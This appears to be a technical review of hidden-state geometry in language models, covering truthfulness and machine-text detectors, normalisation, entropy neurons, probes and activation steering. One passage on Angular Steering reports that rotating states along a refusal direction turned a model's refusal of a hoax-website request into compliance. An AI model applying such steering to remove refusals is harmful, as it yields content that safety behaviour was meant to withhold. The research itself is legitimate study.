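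The labels are imperfect. An answer is labeled true if its BLEURT score, an automatic measure of its similarity to a reference answer, is high enough. With labels from GPT-4o instead, TSV's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 84.2 to 75.1 for Llama but hardly changed for Qwen. TSV still scored higher than the other methods tested, including SAPLMA at 70.7.

Park and colleagues got a similar benefit without adding a vector by training LoRA, a method that learns small changes to a network's weight matrices, with the same labels and loss. LoRA scored 83.6 on TruthfulQA with 3.4 million trained parameters, while v scored 84.2 with 4,096.

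### Why class means alone scored 52.2

Without the added vector, the class means scored 52.2 on TruthfulQA, close to guessing. Adding the vector raised the score to 80.9 before any pseudo-labelling. Park and colleagues conclude that reshaping the hidden states is critical. The experiment probably doesn't test how much information the unmodified final hidden states hold about whether an answer is true.

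The reason is that the class means change slowly. They start in random directions, and each update gives the new data a weight of only 1 per cent, which can turn a mean direction by at most 0.58 degrees. With 32 answers per batch, the first stage makes 20 updates, so neither class mean can turn more than 12 degrees from its starting point. A random direction in 4096 dimensions is about 90 degrees from the true class mean. If the experiment without v kept the default settings, which Park and colleagues don't say, it compared hidden states with two directions that were still mostly random.

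Even well-separated classes would have an AUROC near 50 per cent under these conditions. For the two vMF classes in the previous section, with R = 0.5 and mean directions 5 degrees apart, the best linear classifier has an AUROC of about 99 per cent. After 20 updates from random starts, the difference between the two class means would come almost entirely from the random starts, and the expected AUROC would be 50.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The reported values of 50.8 to 54.1 per cent are about what the random starts alone would produce.

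The second stage can't repair this because it chooses pseudo-labels by comparing answers with the same poor class means. Without v, the score after this stage was 52.0.

This also changes how to interpret the successful version. If the class means barely move during the first stage, they are almost fixed, arbitrary targets, and training finds a v that moves true answers towards one and false answers towards the other. The detector is useful, but its mean directions are weak evidence of where true and false answers lie in the unmodified model.

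A direct test would average the unmodified unit vectors of the labelled true answers, do the same for the false ones, and score new answers along the difference. Park and colleagues don't report this test, which needs no training. They do show a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the unmodified final hidden states, in which the two classes overlap heavily. Because t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together, a small but consistent difference along one direction could easily disappear from the plot.

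SAPLMA's 78.2 is better evidence that unmodified hidden states carry information about truth, though not necessarily in the final layer. Park and colleagues say that it used the model's default embeddings, but they don't name the layer these came from. They ran the baselines in the configurations their inventors recommended, so it may well have been an intermediate layer. SAPLMA's classifier is also a non-linear network, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and it had far more than 32 labels. Its score therefore doesn't show that two mean directions would capture the information.

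It is also unclear what such detectors recognise. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true. The detectors it tested found false answers significantly more easily when those answers were not associated with what the model knows about the subject. These were also the false answers that lay somewhat apart from true ones in its plots. A detector with a high average AUROC could therefore still perform poorly on false answers that the model reaches through real but misleading knowledge.

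Later papers that include TSV offer only a partial check of its results. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) adapted TSV to a framework that also uses the model's own judgement of its answers. With a decay rate of 0.9 instead of 0.99, which lets the class means move about ten times faster, TSV averaged 70.7 over four tests on an 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and 71.9 on a 70-billion one. The framework raised these to 73.5 and 79.8. TSV's averages are well below the 82.5 average of Park and colleagues' four results, but the models and settings differ, so this isn't a failed replication. *TDGNet* (2026) describes TSV as a separating plane fitted to labelled activations. That fits the final scoring step but omits the added vector, which accounted for the improvement in the ablation.

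### Steer-to-Detect and its likelihood-ratio test

Liang and Li's method, Steer-to-Detect, has a different model, the observer, read a finished text. The observer is usually Llama 3.1 8B, and its weights stay fixed. The method adds a learned vector to every token's hidden state at layer 11, averages the hidden states of the final 25 per cent of the tokens over the last eight layers, and rescales the average to length 1.

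The training resembles TSV's, with a softmax loss for the vector and moving averages for the two class means. It uses 512 pairs of human and machine texts in batches of 8 over ten passes, which gives hundreds of updates at a decay rate of 0.9. After 50 updates, the random starting direction has a weight of only about half a per cent, so here the class means do describe the steered representations.

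To classify a text, the detector computes (μ₁ − μ₀) · u, where class 1 is machine-written. The factor κ can be dropped because it rescales all scores equally. If the vMF model with equal κ is correct, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-positive rate detects more machine-written texts. If the model is wrong, the score is still a valid linear score but may not be the best one.

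### What 1,000 calibration texts guarantee

A false positive here means accusing a human writer of using a machine, so Liang and Li set the threshold by a target false-positive rate α. They score a separate set of human texts and choose the lowest threshold that no more than a fraction α of the scores exceed. With 1,000 texts and a target of 1 per cent, the threshold is the 11th-highest score.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration texts, the true false-positive rate differs from α by at most

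√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) + 1/n

For n = 1,000 and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), this is √(3.69 / 2000) + 0.001 = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. A detector with a target of 1 per cent could wrongly flag up to 5.4 per cent of human-written texts without violating the guarantee. Reducing the allowed deviation to half a percentage point would take about 74,000 calibration texts.

The bound is loose because its proof covers all possible thresholds at once. For a single threshold at the 11th-highest of 1,000 scores, a standard result on ordered samples gives a much narrower range. The true false-positive rate averages 1.1 per cent and has a 95 per cent probability of lying between about 0.55 and 1.8 per cent. In Liang and Li's test with a 1 per cent target, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 per cent across four test sets, and the detector found 92.1 to 100 per cent of the machine texts.

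Neither calculation assumes a vMF distribution. Apart from a technical condition on ties, they need only independent calibration texts from the same population as the human texts that the detector will classify. A threshold calibrated on news articles therefore has no guarantee for student essays. Liang and Li also analyse such shifts and conclude that both kinds of error can get worse.

Their second guarantee, on missed machine texts, does depend on the vMF model. It bounds how many more texts the detector misses than an ideal test that knows the true mean directions, for the same added vector. The proof contains a factor of e^(2κ), which the final statement absorbs into an unspecified constant. At d = 4096 and R = 0.5, κ is about 2,730 and the factor is about 10^2371. The theorem therefore shows how the error shrinks as training and calibration improve, but it gives no useful numerical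 bound for a real detector.

### New generators, rewritten texts and other observers

Liang and Li's main benchmark, DetectRL, contains scientific abstracts, news summaries, stories and reviews, along with versions generated by four models from 2023. When they trained and tested on text from the same model, the AUROC was at least 99.8. Detectors kept much of their accuracy on text from a different model, but less of it at strict thresholds. A detector trained on GPT-3.5 texts had an AUROC of 98.3 on Claude Instant texts, but detected only 83.0 per cent of them at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

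Texts from newer generators are harder to detect. Liang and Li also used OpAI-Bench, which has texts from GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other recent models. A detector trained on Gemini texts detected all the Gemini test texts at the 1 per cent rate but only 60.5 per cent of those from GPT-5.4. The strongest competitor in that comparison, a fine-tuned classifier, detected 36.1 per cent.

Rewriting the texts also makes them harder to detect. Polishing them with a language model lowered the detection rate, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, from 96.7 to 23.6 per cent. Translating them into another language and back lowered it to 67.3 per cent, while changing individual characters or words left it above 90 per cent.

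The detection rates in these comparisons use thresholds set from the scores of the test texts themselves. They measure how well the two classes separate after a shift, but not how many human texts a threshold chosen in advance would misclassify as machine-generated. Measuring detection at a very low false-positive rate also requires many human texts. Each DetectRL test set has 1,000, so a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent corresponds to a tenth of a text, and the detection rates reported at that level are interpolated. These interpolated rates were between 79 and 100 per cent, whereas a separate evaluation with 21,686 human texts from other collections measured a detection rate of 38.5 per cent at the same false-positive rate.

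AUROC depends heavily on the choice of observer. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 7B and the older OPT-2.7B all averaged above 99.6, but Mistral 7B averaged 68.5 and Gemma 2 9B averaged 76.5, so size and age don't explain the difference. Liang and Li attribute it to how much the two classes already overlap in each observer. Pooling might also contribute to Gemma's low score, because the method averages hidden states without normalizing their lengths, which gives unusually long vectors more weight. Aparin and Gaintseva found that Gemma's norms vary much more than those of Llama or Qwen. Liang and Li don't test this, and it wouldn't explain Mistral's low score.

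They also list using only one vMF distribution per class as a limitation and suggest mixtures for texts from several domains. This fits the earlier point that their single-peaked histograms can't rule out clusters.

### Classification without the added vector

Liang and Li also ran the test missing from the TSV experiments, estimating the class means directly from unmodified representations. They built a detector this way from GPT-3.5 texts. Its scores for human and machine texts overlapped by 14.1 per cent when the machine texts came from Claude Instant and by 18.3 per cent when they came from Google's PaLM. If the two score distributions were bell curves of equal width, and overlap means the area they share, these figures would correspond to AUROCs of about 98 and 97. Two mean directions in the unmodified model therefore already provide most of the separation between human and machine texts,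 and the added vector mainly improves detection at strict thresholds.

Ordinary classifiers trained on the unmodified averages come even closer. On OpAI-Bench, Liang and Li compared Steer-to-Detect with logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network, all trained on the same pooled representations from Llama 3 8B. The table gives the AUROC (from 0 to 1) and then the share of machine texts detected at a 1 per cent false positive rate, both for texts from generators that weren't in the training data.

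| Sentences edited by a machine | Logistic regression | Small neural network | Steer-to-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 50% | 0.87 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.37 | 0.90 / 0.38 |
| about 75% | 0.96 / 0.71 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.96 / 0.71 |
| 100% | 0.96 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.81 |

The added vector improves the AUROC by at most 0.03 over logistic regression. As Liang and Li acknowledge, the comparison also changes the classifier, so it can't isolate the effect of the vector.

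Logistic regression can learn any linear direction that separates the classes, while the vMF score must use the difference of the mean directions. If the vMF model with equal κ were exact, that difference would be the best direction, and logistic regression could at most match it on a large sample. If the hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, logistic regression can do better by giving the more variable directions less weight. Running both on the same unmodified vectors would therefore test whether the equal-spread assumption hurts classification. Liang and Li report the two results on different benchmarks, so their figures don't answer this question.

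The added vector also moves the representations a long way. On 512 held-out pairs, with Llama 3 8B as the observer, it changed the score (μ₁ − μ₀) · u by an average of −1.67 for human texts and +0.39 for machine texts. Since μ₁ − μ₀ can't be longer than 2, the unit vectors of the human texts must have moved by at least 0.84 on average, which is a turn of at least 49 degrees. Steer-to-Detect thus learns mean directions for a modified network, so its accuracy is weak evidence about how the original network arranges human and machine texts on the sphere.

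## Testing whether vector length carries information

The last RMSNorm discards the length of its input vector, so the length has no effect on the scores for the next token. In earlier layers, length determines how far the remaining layers can turn a hidden state. Classifiers that predict truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from vector length alone do little better than guessing.

### Scale invariance at the last step

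Multiplying the incoming vector x by a positive number c also multiplies its root mean square by c, and the two cancel:

RMSNorm(c·x) = g ⊙ (c·x) / (c·RMS(x)) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x) = RMSNorm(x)

The unembedding matrix therefore receives the same final hidden state and produces the same logits. Two vectors that point the same way, one with norm 50 and the other with norm 5,000, give the same next-token probabilities, apart from the tiny effect of ε.

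The length of the final hidden state z does affect the probabilities, since doubling z would double every logit and make the softmax more confident. But the network can't set this length separately, because the gains and the direction fix it. If u is the direction of z, the ellipsoid equation gives

‖z‖ = √d / √((u₁/g₁)² + … + (u_d/g_d)²)

Rescaling final hidden states to length 1 therefore loses nothing that the gain vector can't restore.

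### Length in earlier layers

Attention modules and perceptrons also normalise their input, so doubling a hidden state x leaves the next module's output F(x) unchanged but changes the sum from x + F(x) to 2x + F(x). If F(x) is perpendicular to x, adding it turns x by an angle whose tangent is ‖F(x)‖ / ‖x‖. A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a state of length 10 by 27 degrees and a state of length 20 by 14 degrees.

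The same reasoning extends to the rest of the network. Suppose that all hidden states at one layer become c times longer. The next sum is

c·x + F(x) = c · (x + F(x)/c)

The next normalisation removes the overall factor c, and the same argument applies to each later module up to the last RMSNorm. Lengthening the states by a factor c therefore has the same effect on the output as dividing everything the later layers add by c, so a state's length determines its weight relative to those additions.

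As the residual stream vector grows, updates of the same length turn it less. If the vector starts at length 10 and every layer adds a vector of length 10 perpendicular to it, the first layer turns it by 45 degrees, the second by 35 and the tenth by 18.

### Confidence on a fixed sphere

If the last step erases length, a model might seem unable to express how sure it is by making its vectors longer or shorter. It can get the same effect by turning them. Suppose that x consists of a part a, which the unembedding matrix reads, and a perpendicular part n, which the matrix nearly ignores. With the gains folded into the matrix W, the logits are approximately

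√d · W a / √(‖a‖² + ‖n‖²)

Adding to n increases the denominator but doesn't change the numerator, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. If n is zero and three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 87, 12 and 2 per cent. If n then grows to 1.73 times the length of a, the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the ranking stays the same but the distribution is flatter.

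Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that trained models use this mechanism. A neuron in a perceptron adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Earlier researchers had noticed last-layer neurons in GPT-2 with long output vectors that hardly favour any token over another, and named them entropy neurons. (The entropy of a probability distribution is higher when the model is less certain.)

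To find out how entropy neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the final normalisation's divisor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained once the divisor was fixed.

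The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small has about a dozen directions, out of 768, along which it shrinks vectors almost to zero. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in six other models, including two Pythia models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. In LLaMA2 7B, they counted 40 of the 4096 dimensions as nearly ignored by the unembedding matrix.

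One GPT-2 neuron, for example, slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. In another test, researchers fed the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they held the neuron at its average value from the first half, entropy in the second half fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming too certain.

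Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which affect confidence without changing the divisor. These neurons shift the logits directly, moving the model's predictions towards or away from the overall token frequencies.

Because of this mechanism, a low cosine similarity between two hidden states can reflect a difference in confidence alone. In the example above, the vectors before and after the change rank the tokens identically but are 60 degrees apart, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5. Entropy neurons could also contribute to the shared direction if they push most hidden states the same way. Projecting hidden states onto the directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero would show how much of R those directions account for.

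### What followed the entropy neurons

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism by removing the division from four GPT-2 models. They replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each vector with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the models further after each replacement. On filtered text, the loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best model with normalisation.

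However, the models became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034 (the paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives its interval as 0.018 to 0.020). Replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages no longer changed the loss. This fits the proposed mechanism, although the effect also weakened in a control model that kept LayerNorm and had the same extra training.

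Letting vector length affect the logits can cause very large losses on some sequences. Without normalisation, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 on one unfiltered collection, compared with 2.4 for the original model. The median barely changed (1.09 compared with 1.01), because a few sequences with extremely confident wrong predictions caused the difference in averages. Vector lengths were still constrained in these models, because training included a term that rewarded similar standard deviations across tokens.

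Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that entropy neurons also affect which token a model chooses. They gave models false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked them to complete the same statements. In Microsoft's small Phi-1.5 model, they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with averages. The model then switched to the false answer on 2.5 per cent of the prompts where it had originally given neither that answer nor the one it learned in training, compared with 0.3 per cent when they replaced random sets of neurons. On prompts it had originally answered from its training, it switched only 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for random sets. The largest shift towards copying was 6.2 per cent, in Llama-3-8B.

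Uniform shrinking can't explain the Llama result, because Tighidet and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token, and dividing all logits by the same number doesn't change which token scores highest. These neurons must therefore also change individual logits a little, enough to change the top token when two are nearly tied.

Their entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B also have shorter output vectors than other neurons, so a long output vector isn't a reliable way to recognise them. This weakens the conclusion in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) that entropy neurons can't explain why base models and versions trained further to be assistants differ in confidence. The paper found largely the same entropy neurons in both, but the search covered only the quarter of neurons with the longest output vectors.

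### Transformers with constant length

Some researchers have built transformers whose hidden states can't change length at all. Zheng and colleagues' GeoNorm (2026) removes the part of each update that points along the current state and uses the rest to rotate the state. Zhang and colleagues generalise this method. With α a learned step size, z_l the perpendicular part of the update and h_l the state at layer l, the angle of rotation is

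θ = p · arctan(β/p), with β = α‖z_l‖ / ‖h_l‖

The parameter p determines how quickly the angle levels off for large updates. At p = 1 the state points in the same direction as it would after ordinary addition of αz_l, but keeps its old length. As p grows, θ approaches β, which gives GeoNorm. If αz_l is as long as the state, the rotation is 45 degrees at p = 1, 53 at p = 2 and 57 in the limit.

Zhang and colleagues trained small GPT-style models with up to 36 layers on up to 6.55 billion tokens. Their constant-length models had the lowest validation losses at 24 and 36 layers, ahead of GeoNorm and of the usual design with a free residual stream. These models also trained successfully in every setting where the usual design diverged. The version with p = 1 did best overall.

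These results are good evidence that small models don't need the length of the residual stream to vary. They don't prove that all tokens can share one length, since the update preserves each token's length and tokens may start with different ones. The comparison with the usual design also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because rotation discards the part of each update that points along the state.

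nGPT, which Ilya Loshchilov and colleagues proposed in 2024, goes further and scales both the hidden states and the vectors in the weight matrices to length 1. Its logits would then be cosines, which are too small for confident predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a logit of 1 for the right token and −1 for all others would give the right token a probability of only 0.015 per cent. The model therefore multiplies its logits by learned factors, which do the work of the radius √d and the gains in an ordinary model. Loshchilov and colleagues reported that nGPT needed several times fewer training steps than a standard GPT to reach the same accuracy. But they changed the weights, the updates and the hidden states together, so the speed-up isn't a measure of what constant length contributes.

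### Probes on raw, normalised and norm-only states

Probes can test what information vector length carries in an ordinary network, where length is not held constant. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a hidden state. Aparin and Gaintseva trained three linear probes for each combination of seven models and four datasets: one on the hidden state h, one on h/‖h‖ and one on the length ‖h‖. The table gives the accuracy of each type of probe in per cent, averaged here over the seven models. Guessing would give about 50.

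| Dataset | Property | Raw state | Normalised state | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 73.6 | 73.7 | 54.0 |
| SST-2 | sentiment of short reviews | 88.1 | 88.1 | 50.3 |
| CivilComments | toxicity | 79.0 | 78.9 | 51.3 |
| IMDB | sentiment of film reviews | 84.9 | 84.8 | 52.2 |

Normalising changed the accuracy by no more than 0.9 points in any of the 28 cases. The norm-only probe's accuracy ranged from 45.2 to 57.9 per cent. Its best result was on truthfulness in Qwen 2.5 7B, where a probe on the raw state reached 70.1 per cent.

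The agreement between the first two probes is less surprising in the Llama and Qwen models, where the norms of last prompt tokens vary by only 6 to 9 per cent, so dividing by them hardly changes the data. Gemma 2 9B is a more demanding test because its norms vary by about 50 per cent, and its two probes still agree within 0.9 points. However, its probes were less accurate overall, at 58 to 75 per cent on raw states, so dividing by the norm could lower their accuracy by less.

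A linear probe on one number can only set a single threshold, so it would miss a pattern in which true answers had medium norms and false ones had either short or long norms. The four datasets also cover only three properties, and length may carry more information about others, such as whether a token comes first in the text. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira review studies of word vectors and of BERT that found that less informative words have shorter vectors and that a word's frequency is related to the norm of its vectors.

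### Rotating hidden states instead of adding to them

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states while it generates text. The standard method adds αs to a state, where α is a number and s is a unit vector in the direction of a feature, such as truthfulness. How far the state turns depends on its length. With α = 10, a state perpendicular to s turns by 27 degrees if its length is 20 and by 6 degrees if its length is 100.

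Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue in *Angular Steering* for rotating the hidden state instead of adding αs, because norms grow with depth and a good α for one layer is wrong for another. They also argue from RMSNorm that direction, not magnitude, is the core unit of representation. Their method picks a plane that contains s and a second direction. As *Selective Steering* (2026) restates it, the method replaces the part of the hidden state in this plane with a vector of equal length at a chosen angle, which leaves the rest of the state and its total length unchanged.

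Vu and Nguyen estimated a refusal direction from 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions. In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B refused a request for a hoax website at an angle of 20 degrees and complied at 200 degrees. They report robust control of refusal and emotion in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models while maintaining general language ability.

They prefer to apply the rotation after the normalisation step in front of each module. The vector there has a nearly fixed length, and the module has only processed inputs of that length, so there is good reason to preserve it. The argument is weaker for the residual stream itself, where the next normalisation discards the vector's length, although later sums still depend on it.

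Spherical Steering, by You and colleagues (2026), rotates hidden states along the sphere towards s and restores their length. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes the method's gate, which compares the state with s and −s under two vMF distributions and rotates only if −s is sufficiently favoured. For a state with cosine t to s, the difference between the two probabilities is tanh(κt). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses κ = 20, so a cosine of −0.05 gives a difference of 0.76 in favour of −s. Here κ acts as a temperature, as in the truthfulness detector of Park and colleagues, and doesn't measure concentration.

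According to Aparin and Gaintseva, such methods preserve the norm because concepts lie mainly in a vector's direction and because keeping the norm protects the quality of the text. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adds that norms at a given layer are tightly concentrated, and restores the original norm for that reason. But changing the norm can still matter even if it hardly varies between texts.

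### Steering at matched angles

Aparin and Gaintseva separated angle from length by comparing methods that turn each state to the same cosine γ with s. If v is the unit vector along the part of the state perpendicular to s, and r is its original norm, rotation gives

y = r · (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

The other method adds just enough of s to reach the same direction and keeps the resulting length. If a state starts perpendicular to s, its length grows from r to r/√(1 − γ²), an increase of 1.05 times at γ = 0.3, 1.15 times at 0.5 and 1.40 times at 0.7. Both methods were applied three quarters of the way through each of the seven models. At large γ, rotation gave much higher perplexity on encyclopedia text and lower scores on a general knowledge test than the other method, although both produced the same directions.

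To isolate the effect of length, they then multiplied the rotated states by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the change, in percentage points, in the score for the steered property.

| Target cosine γ | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 1.2 times the length | Score change, original length | Score change, 1.2 times the length |
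|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, the extra 20 per cent of length reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and did so in every fold of the data. But perplexity was 83.5 times its normal value, so the model could no longer predict ordinary text. At γ = 0.3, where steering achieves most of its benefit with modest degradation, length made almost no difference. The largest length factor tested was 1.2, so the best one for strong steering may be higher.

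Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length provides representational capacity, and that a strongly steered vector of fixed length has too little left for everything else. The scaling rule from the earlier layers offers a more specific explanation. The modules after the steering point receive the same normalised input whatever the scaling factor, so making all states 1.2 times longer is equivalent to reducing everything the remaining layers add to 83 per cent. The improvement could mean that those layers respond badly to the unusual states and that weakening their response helps. Measuring which layers' contributions raise the perplexity might distinguish the two explanations. Scaling down the layers' outputs directly wouldn't, because it is the same intervention.

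Another of their comparisons complicates this result. When they added the same vector αs to every token, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference, even at high strength. The first token, whose norm can be very large, may be the reason. Adding a fixed vector barely changes its direction, whereas the per-token methods rotate it as far as any other token, which may disrupt its role as an attention sink. Leaving the first token unsteered would test this explanation.

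Aparin and Gaintseva did not test either rotation method in its original form. They rotated every token in the residual stream, whereas Vu and Nguyen rotate after the normalisation steps, and You and colleagues rotate only states that pass the gate. The original methods may therefore raise perplexity less than these experiments suggest.

Some evidence also favours fixed length. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports that rotation defended against harmful prompts better than a matched addition that let the norm change. If the two were matched by step size, though, the rotation also turned the states further. For example, a perpendicular step as long as the state turns it by 57 degrees when taken along the sphere but by only 45 degrees when added.

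A direction that works well for probing may not work well for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that probing and steering favour different directions when steering by addition and, where it could make the comparison, by gated rotation. Normalised probes can support the claim that a hidden state's direction encodes concepts, but they don't support any particular way of changing that direction.

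### Running the three probes on one split

A reader can repeat the probe test with a few thousand labelled texts, split into training, validation and test sets. The reader records the hidden state h of each text's last token at one layer, then trains separate logistic regressions on h, h/‖h‖ and ‖h‖. The classes should have similar text lengths and end in the same tokens, since a difference in final punctuation alone can change the norm.

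The coordinates of a unit vector in 4096 dimensions are typically about 0.016, so a penalty on large weights restricts the second probe far more than the first. Standardising every input on the training set and choosing each probe's penalty on the validation set makes the comparison fair. Sorting the norms into ten bins, each with its own weight, lets the norm-only probe detect patterns that a single threshold would miss.

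With 1,000 test texts, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a norm-only result of 52 per cent does not show that vector length carries information. The difference in accuracy between the raw and normalised probes can be estimated more precisely, because the two probes agree on most texts. If they disagree on 20 of the 1,000, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points.

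| Raw against normalised | Norm only | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| equal | chance | the probes find the property only in the direction |
| equal | above chance | length is informative but adds nothing to the direction |
| raw clearly better | above chance | length adds information that the direction lacks |

Logistic regression on h can't compute ‖h‖, a non-linear function of the coordinates, so the raw probe may miss information in the length. A fourth probe, trained on h/‖h‖ and the binned norm, avoids this problem and is the better comparison with the normalised probe.

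The layer determines what a positive result means. If the norm-only probe succeeds on vectors recorded just before the last RMSNorm, their length contains information about the text, but the model can't use it to predict the next token.
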